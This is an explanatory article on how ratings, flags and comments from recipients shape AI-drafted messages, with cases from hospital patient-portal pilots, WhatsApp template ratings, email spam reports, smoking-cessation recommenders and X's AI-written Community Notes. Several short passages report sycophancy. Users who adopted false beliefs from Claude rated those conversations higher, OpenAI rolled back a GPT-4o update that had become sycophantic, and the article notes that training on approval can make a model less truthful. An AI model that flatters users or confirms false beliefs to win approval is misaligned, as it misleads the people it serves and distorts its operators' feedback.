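# How Recipients' Ratings, Flags and Comments Change AI-Written Messages

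## How a recipient's reaction can change later messages

AI systems now write or draft many of the messages that organisations send, such as chat replies, answers to patients, customer notices and the fact-checking notes under social media posts. The system is usually a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. The person who reads such a message is its recipient (in a chat, the user), and the organisation that sends it is the operator. Recipients may tap a heart or a thumbs-down, report a message as wrong, or write back to say what they wanted instead, and an operator can use those reactions to change what the system writes to the next person. Messages may improve as a result, or they may drift towards whatever people like to hear, and much of the research in this area is about telling those two outcomes apart.

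Hospitals have a practical reason to want AI to draft replies to the messages patients send clinicians through online portals. Olsen (2026), in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*, reported on a JAMA study in which patient-written messages rose 153% between 2020 and 2025. However, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, reports that use was low in live pilots and that clinicians still needed to edit nearly every draft before sending it.

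### One message, from draft to reaction

Suppose a patient sees in her portal that her potassium is marked slightly high, and she writes to ask whether she should worry. Software sorts her message by type. At the Dutch academic hospital in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, the types were general, results, medications and paperwork. Each type had its own prompt, or written instructions for the model. The model received the prompt along with the patient's message and selected facts from her chart. In this example, the model drafts a reply saying that her potassium is a little above the usual range, which is common and rarely a cause for concern. A clinician skims the draft and sends it.

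The invented reply is kind and clear, but it doesn't mention a repeat test or the patient's lisinopril, a blood-pressure medicine that can raise potassium. Clinicians who used a real tool of this kind found similar gaps. In *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations*, Shah, Nair and colleagues (2025) surveyed staff at Stanford Health Care after a pilot in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted comments on laboratory, imaging and pathology results. Of 93 respondents, 67 reported higher-quality explanations. However, 13 of the 16 free-text remarks about accuracy were negative, and one clinician objected to the stock reassurance that a result "is common for your age".

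If the patient is relieved, she may tap thumbs-up. If a pharmacist later tells her about the lisinopril, she may report the message or write an annoyed reply. The operator stores her reaction with the message and pools it with other people's. Then somebody reads the complaints, or an automated training run takes in the ratings, and something in the system changes. The change affects what later patients read but rarely helps her, because the reply to her has already gone out. Reactions can also affect messages less formally. One Stanford clinician told Shah and colleagues that patients who got AI-drafted interpretations wrote back with more questions, so the clinician had begun to use the drafts less.

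### What an operator can learn from ratings, flags and comments

A rating is a recipient's score or reaction to one message, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a point on a scale. Giving one takes a single tap, but most people don't. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found hearts on about 0.1% of messages on Meta's AI chatbot. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found thumbs ratings on 0.6% of turns in conversations between Google's developers and a coding assistant.

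A flag is a recipient's report that a message is unwanted, wrong or harmful, and it includes blocks and spam reports. A comment is free text in which a recipient says what is wrong with a message or how to change it. Interfaces often pair a rating with a comment. In Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, interface guidelines from Amazon Web Services, a thumbs-down opens a box with reasons to tick and an optional text field, but a thumbs-up does not. An operator who follows the guidelines therefore collects reasons for complaints and hardly any for approval. Recipients also comment without being asked. When Nam and colleagues ran software over the developers' ordinary follow-up messages, it detected approval or annoyance in about 8% of interactions, more than 13 times the rate of explicit ratings.

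How much recipients' reactions help depends on which quality of the message the operator cares about. Tone and perceived empathy depend largely on the reader's impression, so a recipient's rating comes close to measuring them directly. Perceived empathy is how much understanding and care for the person addressed a reader judges a message to show, regardless of what produced it. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down combines warmth, usefulness and relief in one answer, so researchers who want to separate them use longer scales. Clarity is harder to measure this way because recipients know when a sentence has confused them, but not when they have confidently misread it.

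Accuracy is even harder for patients to rate, because they can't mark down an omission they haven't noticed. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had physicians grade a model's medical answers for accuracy, then showed those answers to lay readers alongside answers by doctors. Readers rated their understanding of the low-accuracy AI answers at 4.56 out of 5, the high-accuracy AI answers at 4.53 and the doctors' answers at 4.32. In a further experiment, readers found the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers.

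Training helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator compared physicians' answers about medicines with a chatbot's. They agreed almost completely on which answers were better (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.943, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance). They agreed much less on which answers contained factual errors (0.486). The expert found errors in 39 of 70 chatbot answers, while the advanced evaluator found them in only 23. All three preferred the physicians' answers, which also had fewer errors by every evaluator's count, so preference matched accuracy in this case. But evaluators' agreement on which message is better doesn't guarantee that any of them has reliably spotted the mistakes.

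Flags and comments give an operator more information than ratings do. An error report identifies a message that somebody can check, but people also report messages that are correct but unwelcome, and the absence of reports proves very little. In the potassium case, the most useful reaction would be a comment that the reply had ignored her lisinopril, because a clinician could check that against her chart in a minute. Such comments are rare, and somebody has to read them.

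The difference between what recipients like and what is accurate matters most when a message pleases them because it is wrong. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering someone when the facts or the situation call for correction. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found in *Who's in Charge?* that conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of Claude.

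### Who responds

Ratings can mislead even an operator who only wants to know whether recipients are satisfied, because the people who respond are not a representative sample of those who read the message. Suppose a notice goes to 10,000 recipients, of whom 80% are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied recipients and 10% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the 8,000 satisfied recipients give 160 positive ratings and the 2,000 dissatisfied ones give 200 negative ratings. Only 44% of the ratings are positive, although 80% of recipients were satisfied.

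If q is the share of recipients who are satisfied, and a and b are the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied recipients, the positive share of ratings is qa / (qa + (1 − q)b). This equals q only when a and b are equal or everyone feels the same way. The operator has only the two counts, which are not enough to determine all three unknowns. For example, a notice that satisfied 44% of its readers, with a 3.6% response rate in both groups, would have produced the same 160 positive and 200 negative ratings.

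Comparisons over time are somewhat more reliable, but only if response habits stay the same. If satisfaction with the invented notice rose from 80% to 85%, the positive share would rise from 44% to 53%, which is at least the right direction. If the operator instead made the thumbs-up button easier to find, and the share of satisfied recipients who used it rose from 2% to 4%, the positive share would rise to 62% without any change in the notice.

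Real channels show skews of this size. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system whose ratings suggested 34% satisfactory quality, against an estimated true figure of 83%. The 83% comes from an earlier publication of their own correction method, so it is weaker evidence than a hand count. They also simulated biased feedback on a public dataset in which 62.5% of responses counted as good. The raw ratings averaged 26%. Their correction raised the estimate to 55%, but only when they supplied rough knowledge of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. Without that knowledge, the versions they tested were off by 22 to 33 percentage points.

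The skew could also be towards praise. In the Claude data of Sharma and colleagues, 79.8% of some 564,000 rated interactions received a thumbs-up. These ratings, too, came only from people who chose to give them, so the figure doesn't show whether users who left no rating were happier or unhappier than those who did. Rating habits may also differ between groups of users. *Working with AI* (2025) raises this caution about thumbs ratings of Microsoft's Copilot, since people who do some kinds of task may be harsher critics than people who do others.

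### Three places where feedback can act

To act on the complaint about lisinopril, an operator can change a template, a prompt or the model's parameters. A template is a fixed message with blanks, approved once and sent many times. The parameters are the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, set during training, that determine which words it produces.

| Place of change | Speed | Reach | Reversal |
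|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Minutes to edit, plus time for approval | Every copy of one message | Restore the old text |
| Prompt | Minutes to edit, days to months to test | Every message drafted under that prompt | Restore the old instructions |
| Parameters | Days of computing, plus testing before release | Potentially every message from the model, on any subject | Bring back the whole earlier model |

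An operator who edits a template knows exactly what the next recipient will read. If the operator adds a sentence about blood-pressure medicines to the standard notice on high potassium, it will appear in every copy, including those for patients who take none. A prompt is more flexible but less predictable, because the model may follow a new instruction well in one reply and clumsily in another. A prompt instruction also can't supply missing facts, so telling the model to mention relevant medicines does nothing if the software never passes it the medication list.

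*Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes a laborious process of prompt revision at Ohio State University. In each round, physicians read between 30 and 200 drafted replies to patients and discussed their tone, information and helpfulness with analysts, who then rewrote the prompt. Over six months, the team completed five rounds for general messages and four for clerical ones. Of 201 drafts from the last rounds, 89 still had faults in the information they gave, and the physicians who had stayed to the end voted unanimously against adoption. The drafts came from GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old and had no access to medication lists or test results for general messages. The outcome therefore reflects the tool and its access to charts as much as the method of revision. The reviewers were physicians, who could spot errors that patients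 might have missed.

A change to the model's parameters affects the widest range of later messages. Training on ratings of test-result replies can alter how a model answers questions about tax, and nobody can then remove the influence of a single rating. Changing the parameters is also slower. One training round at Meta took Han and colleagues one to two days on 256 high-end processors. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company reduced the effects of a faulty GPT-4o update with a new prompt within one night, while returning to the earlier model took about 24 hours.

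### How reactions enter a model's parameters

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model on examples. They start with a pre-trained model, which has learned only to continue text, and give it prompts paired with good responses. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. People write some of the examples and existing models write others. A clinician's corrected reply about potassium could be one of these examples. Recipients' reactions can help developers choose examples, and Nam and colleagues suggest filtering conversations by the sentiment users express to find successes and failures worth training on.

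A reward model is a second model that developers train to predict how people would rate a response. They usually train it on preference data, which records which of two or more responses a person chose. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the reward model gives each response a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. Han and colleagues instead used single reactions, training a reward model on a million messages labelled 1 for a heart and 0 for none to estimate the probability that a response will receive a heart. A good answer that nobody reacted to gets the same label as a bad one, so the training data has the same non-response problem.

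Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the reward model's scores to train the model that writes the messages. That model generates several responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely and the others less likely, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. People don't read most of these responses, so accuracy affects training only to the extent that the original raters noticed it or developers add a separate signal for it. OpenAI describes combining signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the relative weights of these signals affect how the resulting model behaves.

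The "human" in the name has mostly meant paid annotators, who compare responses under written guidelines. They are third-party raters, meaning they judge messages written to somebody else. Recipients are first-party raters, like the volunteers in *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal*, who tried an assistant for interpreting their own test results. Han and colleagues argue that annotators' priorities may not match those of everyday users. This seems right but incomplete. An annotator does not know what the patient was worried about, but an operator can pay one to look up the side effects of lisinopril, and can have every sampled message judged, including bad and dull ones. Han and colleagues kept annotator-based rewards for helpfulness and safety, partly because their heart-based model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals.

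### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Operators' own accounts can show that complaints led to a new template or prompt, but they seldom include a comparison group, so they are weak evidence that the new wording was better. Public records of ratings and comments, such as those for fact-checking notes on social media, let researchers follow one text through its revisions, although raters still choose what to rate.

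An A/B test, in which an operator randomly gives users different versions and compares their behaviour, can show that a change caused more hearts or fewer complaints, but somebody has to check the messages to find out whether they became more accurate. Offline experiments use stored conversations to test whether a model can learn from comments at all, without exposing live users to the result. Mathematical work identifies the conditions under which training on approval makes a model less truthful, and audits of preference data test whether those conditions hold in practice.

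Laboratory training experiments come closest to isolating the cause. Researchers train copies of a model to be warmer or to win approval, then score them on questions with known answers, although these tests differ from real correspondence. Experiments with readers can measure both how much people like a message and what they believe or decide after reading it. Such a study could detect cases like the potassium patient's, in which she gave a thumbs-up to a reply that left out her medicine.

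## Operating practice: how complaints, ratings and edits change templates and prompts

An operator can act on recipients' feedback without training a model. It can stop sending a template that draws complaints, pick a different message for the next person, or rewrite the prompt that generates its drafts. In each case the operator knows exactly what it changed, but it usually knows much less about why recipients reacted as they did.

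### How WhatsApp holds back and pauses templates

Large senders on Meta's messaging app WhatsApp can start a conversation only with a template that Meta has already approved, as Meta's *Ways To Manage Your Businesses Chats On WhatsApp* (2025) explains. The rules make no distinction between templates that people wrote and templates that an AI drafted. A recipient can block or report the business, give a reason for blocking, or press "interested" or "not interested" on an offer. Meta also tracks how many recipients read the message. Meta's *Template quality rating* sets out how these reactions become a colour:

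| Rating | What Meta has received | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | No feedback or reading data yet | The business can send the template |
| Green | Little or no negative feedback | The business can send the template |
| Yellow | Negative feedback from several users, or low read rates | The business can send it, but Meta may soon pause or disable it |
| Red | Negative feedback from several users, or low read rates | Meta pauses or disables it |

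Meta describes the yellow and red ratings in almost the same words and gives no cut-offs, so a business can't work out how many blocks a template can get before its rating drops. A template can also turn red without any complaints if too few people read it. Someone who never opened a message has seen at most the sender's name and a preview of the opening words, so a low read rate is weak evidence about the rest of the text.

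New marketing templates start with an unknown rating, and Meta may hold back part of a mailing until it sees how the first recipients react. Suppose a pharmacy chain has an AI draft a flu-jab offer for 50,000 customers. Under the procedure in Meta's *Template pacing*, Meta sends the messages normally up to an undisclosed threshold, then holds the rest. If the early feedback is good, Meta releases them. If the feedback is bad enough to make the rating low, Meta drops every held message, pauses the template and notifies the pharmacy's administrators, who can change the text or the mailing list before trying again. Utility templates, which carry messages such as order updates, face this check only in the seven days after Meta pauses one of the business's utility templates.

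The check has to be quick because some offers expire. Meta aims to deliver even the held messages in its fastest campaigns within an hour in 99% of cases. If too few people have reacted by its time limit, it releases the rest anyway, so a lack of reactions counts in the template's favour. The short window is also more likely to catch complaints that people can make as soon as they see the message. A customer who turns up on Saturday to find that the flu-jab offer ended on Friday has a good reason to complain, but by then all 50,000 messages have gone out.

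Meta also pauses a template whose rating drops to red later. According to Meta's *Template pausing*, the pause lasts three hours the first time and six hours the second, and the third time, Meta disables the template. (The rating page instead lists a red template as one that a business can still send but may soon lose.) These pauses end automatically, and Meta then resets the rating based on the most recent feedback. A business has to restart a template by hand if Meta paused it during the early check.

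A business can therefore wait out a pause without editing the template. Waiting may be faster than editing, because Meta has to review and approve an edited template before the business can send it again. If Meta disables a template, the business can edit and resubmit it. Meta doesn't supply better wording at any stage.

### What a business can learn from a block

The system probably protects people from templates they dislike. It is much less useful for improving the text, because the reactions contain little information about it. DoubleTick's *Understanding Account Quality*, a help page from a company that sells WhatsApp tools, lists the reasons a person can select when blocking a business: no longer needed, didn't sign up, spam, offensive messages, or no reason. "Offensive" could be a complaint about tone, but there is no option for a message that was confusing or false.

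If the pharmacy sent a well-written flu-jab offer to people who never signed up for offers, and a muddled collection notice to people waiting for a prescription, the offer would probably attract more blocks, even though the notice is the one that needs rewriting. An operator that told an AI to revise the template with the most blocks would have it revise the wrong one.

Meta's page on pausing suggests that businesses look at whom they target as well as what they wrote. WhatsApp (2026), in a guide for marketers, points businesses to each template's read rate and top block reason. It also suggests that quality may have fallen because the business sent more messages than usual, added a new template, or has a chatbot that stopped resolving people's questions. The guide recommends introducing one new use at a time and watching for warnings over 7 to 10 days. This is sensible because a business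 that changes its text and its audience in the same week can't separate their effects.

The guide's advice on wording is uneven in quality. It recommends short sentences. It also recommends putting important information first, which makes sense because WhatsApp cuts off messages after five lines unless the reader taps for more. It claims that people are more likely to respond to warm, friendly and personal language, but gives no figures. It also tells businesses to refresh their templates every few weeks because audiences tire of them. If that is right, a template's figures can get worse just because people have seen it before.

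A template's ratings can also improve for reasons unrelated to its text. Meta may deliver fewer marketing messages to people who are unlikely to engage, based partly on how many they have been reading, and WhatsApp tells businesses to give customers who have stopped engaging a break. Both measures are considerate to recipients, but they also remove likely complainers from the next mailing, so a template can appear to improve while its wording stays the same. An A/B test of two wordings on the same list would avoid this problem.

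### Spam reports in email

Email has a similar arrangement, called the complaint feedback loop. When a recipient clicks "report spam", the mailbox provider can report this to the sender. RFC 6449, part of a numbered series of internet engineering documents, described how to run such a loop. Senders had to register by hand with each mailbox provider, because providers treated the reports as a privilege and wanted to know that a sender was legitimate (Benecke, 2023, *Complaint Feedback Loop Address Header*).

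Benecke's RFC 9477 proposes a way to avoid the registration. The sender puts a complaint address in the message's header, the block of technical information that most readers never see. If a recipient reports the message, the provider checks a digital signature that covers the address and then sends the report to that address. The proposal is experimental and is not an internet standard.

RFC 9477 requires the report to contain the message's identifier but lets the provider leave out the body and the other header lines to protect the recipient's privacy. The sender can use the identifier to look up which text it sent, but it receives no explanation from the recipient. The sender decides what to do next, and Benecke warns against automatic rules that act too fast. In his example, someone emails an invitation to friends, one of them marks it as spam, and the sender's email company suspends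 the account. He also notes that attackers can forge complaints.

Gmail reports spam complaints to senders in aggregate. A sender can attach an identifier to each campaign, and the dashboard shows the share of that campaign's messages that recipients marked as spam, if there are enough reports. In principle, a sender could give two wordings separate identifiers and compare their rates. However, Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* warns that a low rate may be misleading. The rate counts only messages that reached the inbox before somebody reported them. If Gmail has begun to filter a sender's messages into the spam folder, few people see them in the inbox and report them, so a high complaint rate can suddenly fall to zero.

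Suppose 10,000 people receive a notice in their inbox and 30 report it. The next day, Gmail sends the same notice to spam for 9,000 of them, and three of the 1,000 people who still get it in their inbox complain. If the operator had rewritten the notice overnight, it might have credited the new wording with the 90% drop in complaints.

Gmail's spam limits are strict enough that a handful of reports can matter to an operator. In its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Google tells organisations that send about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to keep reported spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. If 5,000 messages reach inboxes in a day, five reports would reach the lower limit and 15 the upper one. Rates above 0.1% already hurt delivery. A sender above 0.3% also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days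 in a row. According to emailexpert's *Gmail’s 0.1% spam threshold just became a warning, not a target*, Gmail's tools now warn senders as soon as they pass 0.1%.

These penalties apply to the sender as a whole, so they are an imprecise guide to wording. Google notes that high spam rates harm delivery of every type of message from a sender. Complaints about a hospital's fundraising emails could therefore make its appointment reminders less likely to arrive, however clear and accurate the reminders are. WhatsApp has a milder version of this problem. AWS's *Understanding phone number quality rating in WhatsApp* explains that Meta also scores a business's phone number on recipients' reactions over the past seven days, with more weight on recent messages. A persistently poor score can restrict everything the business sends.

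### Choosing the next message from ratings

Blocks and spam reports can remove a bad message, but to send a better one, an operator needs to know what people prefer. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts tried to learn this from ratings in a system that sent motivational messages to smokers. Health professionals, researchers and current or former smokers wrote all 261 messages, and the algorithm only chose which one each person got next.

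Sadasivam, Borglund and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a Collective Intelligence Tailored Messaging System on Smoking Cessation*, began by asking 846 current or former smokers to rate 20 messages each. Raters used a five-point scale to say how much they agreed that the message influenced them to quit. This produced 16,920 ratings, which covered about 8% of the possible rater-message pairs, and the algorithm had to estimate the rest.

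It used Bayesian probabilistic matrix factorisation, which gives each person i a short list of numbers, u_i, and each message j another, v_j. The predicted rating is the expected value of their product, u_i · v_j. In an invented example, a smoker with the list (2, 1) and a message with the list (1.5, 0.8) would give 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.8. A message with the list (0.5, 2) would give 3.0, so the system would send her the first message. The algorithm finds numbers that fit the known ratings, without anyone deciding in advance what they stand for. Because the method is Bayesian, it averages over many plausible sets of values.

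Each new rating from the smoker changed the system's estimate of how she would rate other messages, and so could change what she received next. The system considered only messages that suited her stated readiness to quit, and from those it sent what she was likely to rate highly.

The trial randomly assigned 120 smokers to this system or to an older one that chose from the same messages by fixed rules. Both groups received daily messages by email and rated 30 of them. The average rating in the new system's group reached 4 ("agree") on about three-quarters of the days, against just under half in the comparison group. The two groups' overall averages were close, though, at 4.10 and 3.86 over the first 12 days and 4.05 and 3.98 afterwards. The comparison group's average was just below 4, so slightly higher ratings were enough to bring many more days up to 4.

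Any effect on smoking was smaller still. Among people who completed the follow-up, 36% in the new system's group had stopped for at least a day, compared with 32% in the other group. With 55 and 34 people in the two groups, this difference could easily be chance, but the trial was also too small to rule out a useful benefit.

The benefit did not appear in a larger trial. Faro, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of a Machine Learning Recommender System and Viral Peer Marketing Intervention*, enrolled 1,487 smokers and again had both systems choose from the same set of messages. After six months, 35.4% of those whose messages depended on ratings reported not smoking in the past week, compared with 40.1% of those with the rule-based selection. The difference was not statistically significant, and only 801 people answered the final survey. Counting everyone who didn't answer as a smoker lowered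 the figures to 19.7% and 20.9%.

Faro and colleagues suggest that the older system was hard to beat, since an earlier trial had shown that it worked, and that ratings from some 900 people were too few to learn from. Both explanations are plausible. The system also had few ratings from the people it was trying to help. In the 2016 trial, Sadasivam and colleagues made part of participants' payment depend on rating messages, and 78% rated all 30. The later trial paid nothing for ratings. In *Evaluating the use of a recommender system for selecting optimal messages*, Chen, Houston and colleagues (2021) report that 38% of the 731 people they examined in that trial's ratings-based group never rated a message. The average participant rated 24% of the messages.

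Chen and colleagues also found that people who rated more messages were more likely to quit. The odds of quitting were 2.7 times as high in the most active group as among those who never rated. People who were determined to stop smoking may have been more willing to rate, so this result doesn't show that rating helped them quit. The analysis also widened the gap by counting anyone who missed the final survey as a smoker, because people who rated few messages were more likely to miss it.

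The newest trial in this line is Adapt2Quit, which sends text messages to smokers on low incomes. Kamberi, Weitz and colleagues (2025) report in *Testing a Machine Learning–Based Adaptive Motivational System for Socioeconomically Disadvantaged Smokers (Adapt2Quit)* that the trial enrolled 757 people and finished its follow-up in November 2024, but the main results are still to come. Quitting will be verified with a carbon monoxide test, a stronger measure than self-report. However, the comparison group gets no motivational messages. If more people quit in the Adapt2Quit group, the messages will probably be part of the reason, but the trial won't show whether choosing them by ratings was better than choosing them by rules.

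So far, the ratings have helped an algorithm find messages that people say influence them, but there is no good evidence that those messages influence them more than other messages do. This is a little surprising, because the rating question was about quitting, the outcome the researchers wanted, and not about whether the message was pleasant to read.

### Revising prompts for replies to patients

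Hospitals that use AI to draft replies to patients can respond to feedback by editing the prompt to change the drafts. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, found 23 studies of such drafts, all from the United States. Seven took place in live record systems, all using GPT-4 inside software from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the drafts' faults are a poor guide to what a current model would write. The studies are more useful as a record of how hospitals collected and used feedback.

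In one pilot, Garcia and colleagues offered 9,621 drafts to 162 clinicians, who used 20% of them on average. Such studies typically count a draft as used when the clinician clicks "Start with Draft" instead of "Start Blank Reply", so the figure is a poor measure of how much of the AI's text reached patients. In their comments, the clinicians named tone, relevance and accuracy as obstacles. They also reported less exhaustion and a lighter task load, though they spent as long on their replies as before.

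Afshar and colleagues tested whether a revised prompt would do better. Their 27 physicians could give each draft a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After the team rewrote the prompt, thumbs-downs became less common, but the physicians used the drafts no more often than before. Clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. It seems drafts can become less irritating without becoming worth using. Physicians who disliked the tool may also have stopped rating it, which is hard to tell without a comparison group. Use later rose to 36%, but 17 nurses had joined by then, so the increase can't be attributed to the new prompt.

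Some revisions add information from the patient's chart to the prompt. English and colleagues found that some replies became useful once the prompt included the assessment and plan from the patient's last visit, though overall use in that pilot was still only 12%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* links better drafts to both repeated prompt revision and added chart context. The added context seems more promising for accuracy, because instructions alone can't supply missing facts.

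Baxter and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to draft replies to 50 messages from unhappy patients. Better prompts fixed some of the drafts' problems, but the replies could still inflame an emotional exchange.

*Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI* (Kaur, Budko and colleagues, 2025) includes the full prompt, which the team developed by trial and error. It tells the model to be concise, compassionate and medically accurate, preferably in under 150 characters, and to ask questions if the patient hasn't given enough information. In a blind comparison, 49 clinicians rated the resulting replies as more empathetic than doctors' replies (3.57 against 3.07 out of 5) and about as accurate (4.05 against 3.95). Kaur and colleagues did not ask patients for their views, leaving that to later research.

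### Whose feedback reaches the prompt

The drafts are intended for clinicians to use, but patients receive the messages, and feedback from patients is scarce. Of the 23 studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, 21 involved clinicians or other clinical experts and only five involved patients or other laypeople. The lay participants typically judged tone, chose the reply they preferred or guessed who had written it. Researchers generally didn't ask them whether a reply was clinically sound.

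A good argument for relying on clinicians is that they can see the chart and are far more likely to notice a dangerous omission. But their own interests also affect what they complain about. In a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues, some physicians found the drafts too nice and too quick to suggest a visit. According to Kaur and colleagues, most of the physicians edited the drafts to remove inaccuracies or recommendations for appointments. Deleting an error helps the patient, but deleting an offer of an appointment may remove exactly what she wanted. A hospital that revised its prompt to reduce editing would treat both the errors and the offers as faults. The prompt in Kaur and colleagues' own study instead tells the model to direct patients to the doctor's office.

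Edits can also mislead about tone. In Tai-Seale and colleagues' examples, physicians kept the drafts' pleasantries but rewrote the substance. This doesn't prove that the tone was right, because a busy physician has little reason to delete a kind sentence that does no harm. The edits also don't show whether the patient found such a sentence comforting or hollow.

Asking patients about the message they received wouldn't fully solve this, because the clinician has already edited the AI's draft. If a patient complains that a reply was cold, the hospital has to compare the draft with the sent version to find out whether the prompt or the clinician was responsible.

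A project by Yan and colleagues is the clearest case of patients helping to revise a prompt. The team revised its prompt using 116 messages from five physicians' inboxes, checked it on 200 more, then tried it on 761 in live use. Five physicians decided whether they would send, edit or reject each draft, and five patient advisers rated tone, overall quality and whether the reply answered the question. After the revisions, the physicians accepted significantly more drafts and the patients reported better tone and quality.

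This is encouraging, but the test was small. The advisers were experienced portal users rating replies to other people's questions. The messages they rated in the early rounds included the 116 that the team had used to revise the prompt, which probably made the results look better than they should. In their summary, Hu and colleagues describe the patients mainly as judges of the finished drafts, so it is unclear how much the patients' opinions shaped the wording of the prompt.

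Going by the review's summaries, none of the 23 studies describes software that automatically rewrote a prompt based on patients' comments. In pilots like these, a patient's complaint that a reply had ignored her lisinopril could affect the prompt only if a staff member read it and passed it on.

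## Complete public records: ratings and comments on AI-written Community Notes

Hospitals and retailers rarely publish people's reactions to their messages, so outsiders mostly learn about those reactions from pilots and summaries. The social media platform X, formerly Twitter, is an exception. Its users write and rate Community Notes, short fact-checks that appear under potentially misleading posts. X publishes the data and the code that determines each note's status from its ratings, so researchers can study failed notes as well as successful ones. AI systems have also written notes since 2025, and since February 2026 an AI has revised some of its own drafts in response to users' comments.

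### How X decides which notes to display

X calls the volunteers who write and rate notes contributors. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) explains that newcomers can only rate notes until their score reaches five, when they can also write them. The score rises when a rating matches the note's eventual verdict and falls when it doesn't, which gives newcomers a reason to guess how others will rate. Contributors are slightly unusual recipients because a note addresses everyone who sees the post, and they are the part of that audience who signed up to judge drafts.

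A contributor rates a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful (1, 0.5 or 0) and can tick reasons. X doesn't simply average these ratings. It uses bridging, which scores a message by whether people who usually disagree both rate it helpful. As Li, De and colleagues explain in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), the core of the algorithm predicts each rating like this:

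predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall mean, i_u is how generous the rater usually is, f_u is the rater's viewpoint, f_n is the note's slant, and i_n is the note's intercept, which X uses as its helpfulness score. The algorithm estimates these numbers from the ratings, without data on raters' politics. Even so, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes the rater factor, f_u, as closely aligned with ideology, with negative values on the left and positive values on the right.

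Suppose 20 people rate each of two notes. To keep the arithmetic simple, let μ be 0.4, let all the raters be equally generous (i_u = 0), and give left-leaning raters a factor of −1 and right-leaning raters a factor of +1.

| | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Helpful overall | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 16 of 16 say helpful | 0 of 4 say helpful | 80% | −0.5 | 0.1 |
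| Note B | 7 of 10 say helpful | 7 of 10 say helpful | 70% | 0 | 0.3 |

For note A, 0.4 + i_n − f_n must equal 1 on the left and 0.4 + i_n + f_n must equal 0 on the right, so i_n is 0.1 and f_n is −0.5. For note B, both sides average 0.7, so i_n is 0.3 and f_n is 0. Note A would win a popular vote, but it ranks below note B here because the algorithm attributes most of note A's support to its slant.

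The real algorithm also pulls every intercept towards zero, and the pull matters most when a note has few ratings. Suppose the pull has the same weight as five ratings (an invented figure), and every rater calls a note helpful, a rating 0.6 above the mean. With n ratings, the intercept is 0.6n / (n + 5), which is 0.30 after five ratings and 0.55 after 50. X displays a note only if its score passes a threshold, so a good note can fail because too few people rated it.

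### A note that changes in response to comments

X launched Collaborative Notes on 5 February 2026. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), Grok, the AI model that X users already consult in replies, now drafts a note when a "top writer" requests one. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. The system gathers the post, its replies, any images or video and any existing notes, and the model writes a draft. Automatic checks reject drafts that look like spam, read oddly or get a low accuracy score from a model, and the system makes up to ten attempts to produce a draft that passes.

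Contributors then rate the draft and can say in their own words what to change. The scoring code needs at least five ratings to run. The system fairly readily replaces a note that has a "not helpful" verdict, but applies a very strict standard before changing one that contributors have found helpful, unless that note turns out to be inaccurate. It suppresses rewrites that make only minor changes and notifies contributors whether it accepted their suggestions. The note's status becomes final after two weeks without a change.

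This uses comments more directly than anything in the hospital pilots, because a contributor's complaint can change the note it is about without having to change the model's parameters or general prompt. Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes, told Engadget that the arrangement also offers "continuous learning from community feedback", but the process De and colleagues describe only rewrites individual notes.

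De and colleagues collected every collaborative note up to 5 May 2026, a total of 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Even among these volunteers, only about one in 20 reactions was a suggestion. Two of the researchers developed categories from a sample of 100 suggestions, then had GPT-5.5 sort the rest. Its labels for what people wanted agreed well with the researchers' own (Cohen's kappa was 0.78 with one and 0.85 with the other, where 1 is perfect agreement).

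| What the suggestion does | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges a claim in the note | The full clip shows the speaker meant something else | 40.1% |
| Comments on X's rules or the need for a note | "Note not needed" | 21.4% |
| Asks for context | Explain how net worth differs from cash | 15.7% |
| Criticises a source | Wikipedia isn't reliable enough | 7.3% |
| Makes a personal or moral judgement | The note defends a bad person | 6.7% |
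| Objects to AI | Notes should come from the community | 4.8% |
| Edits wording or layout | Put the sources on a new line | 4.1% |

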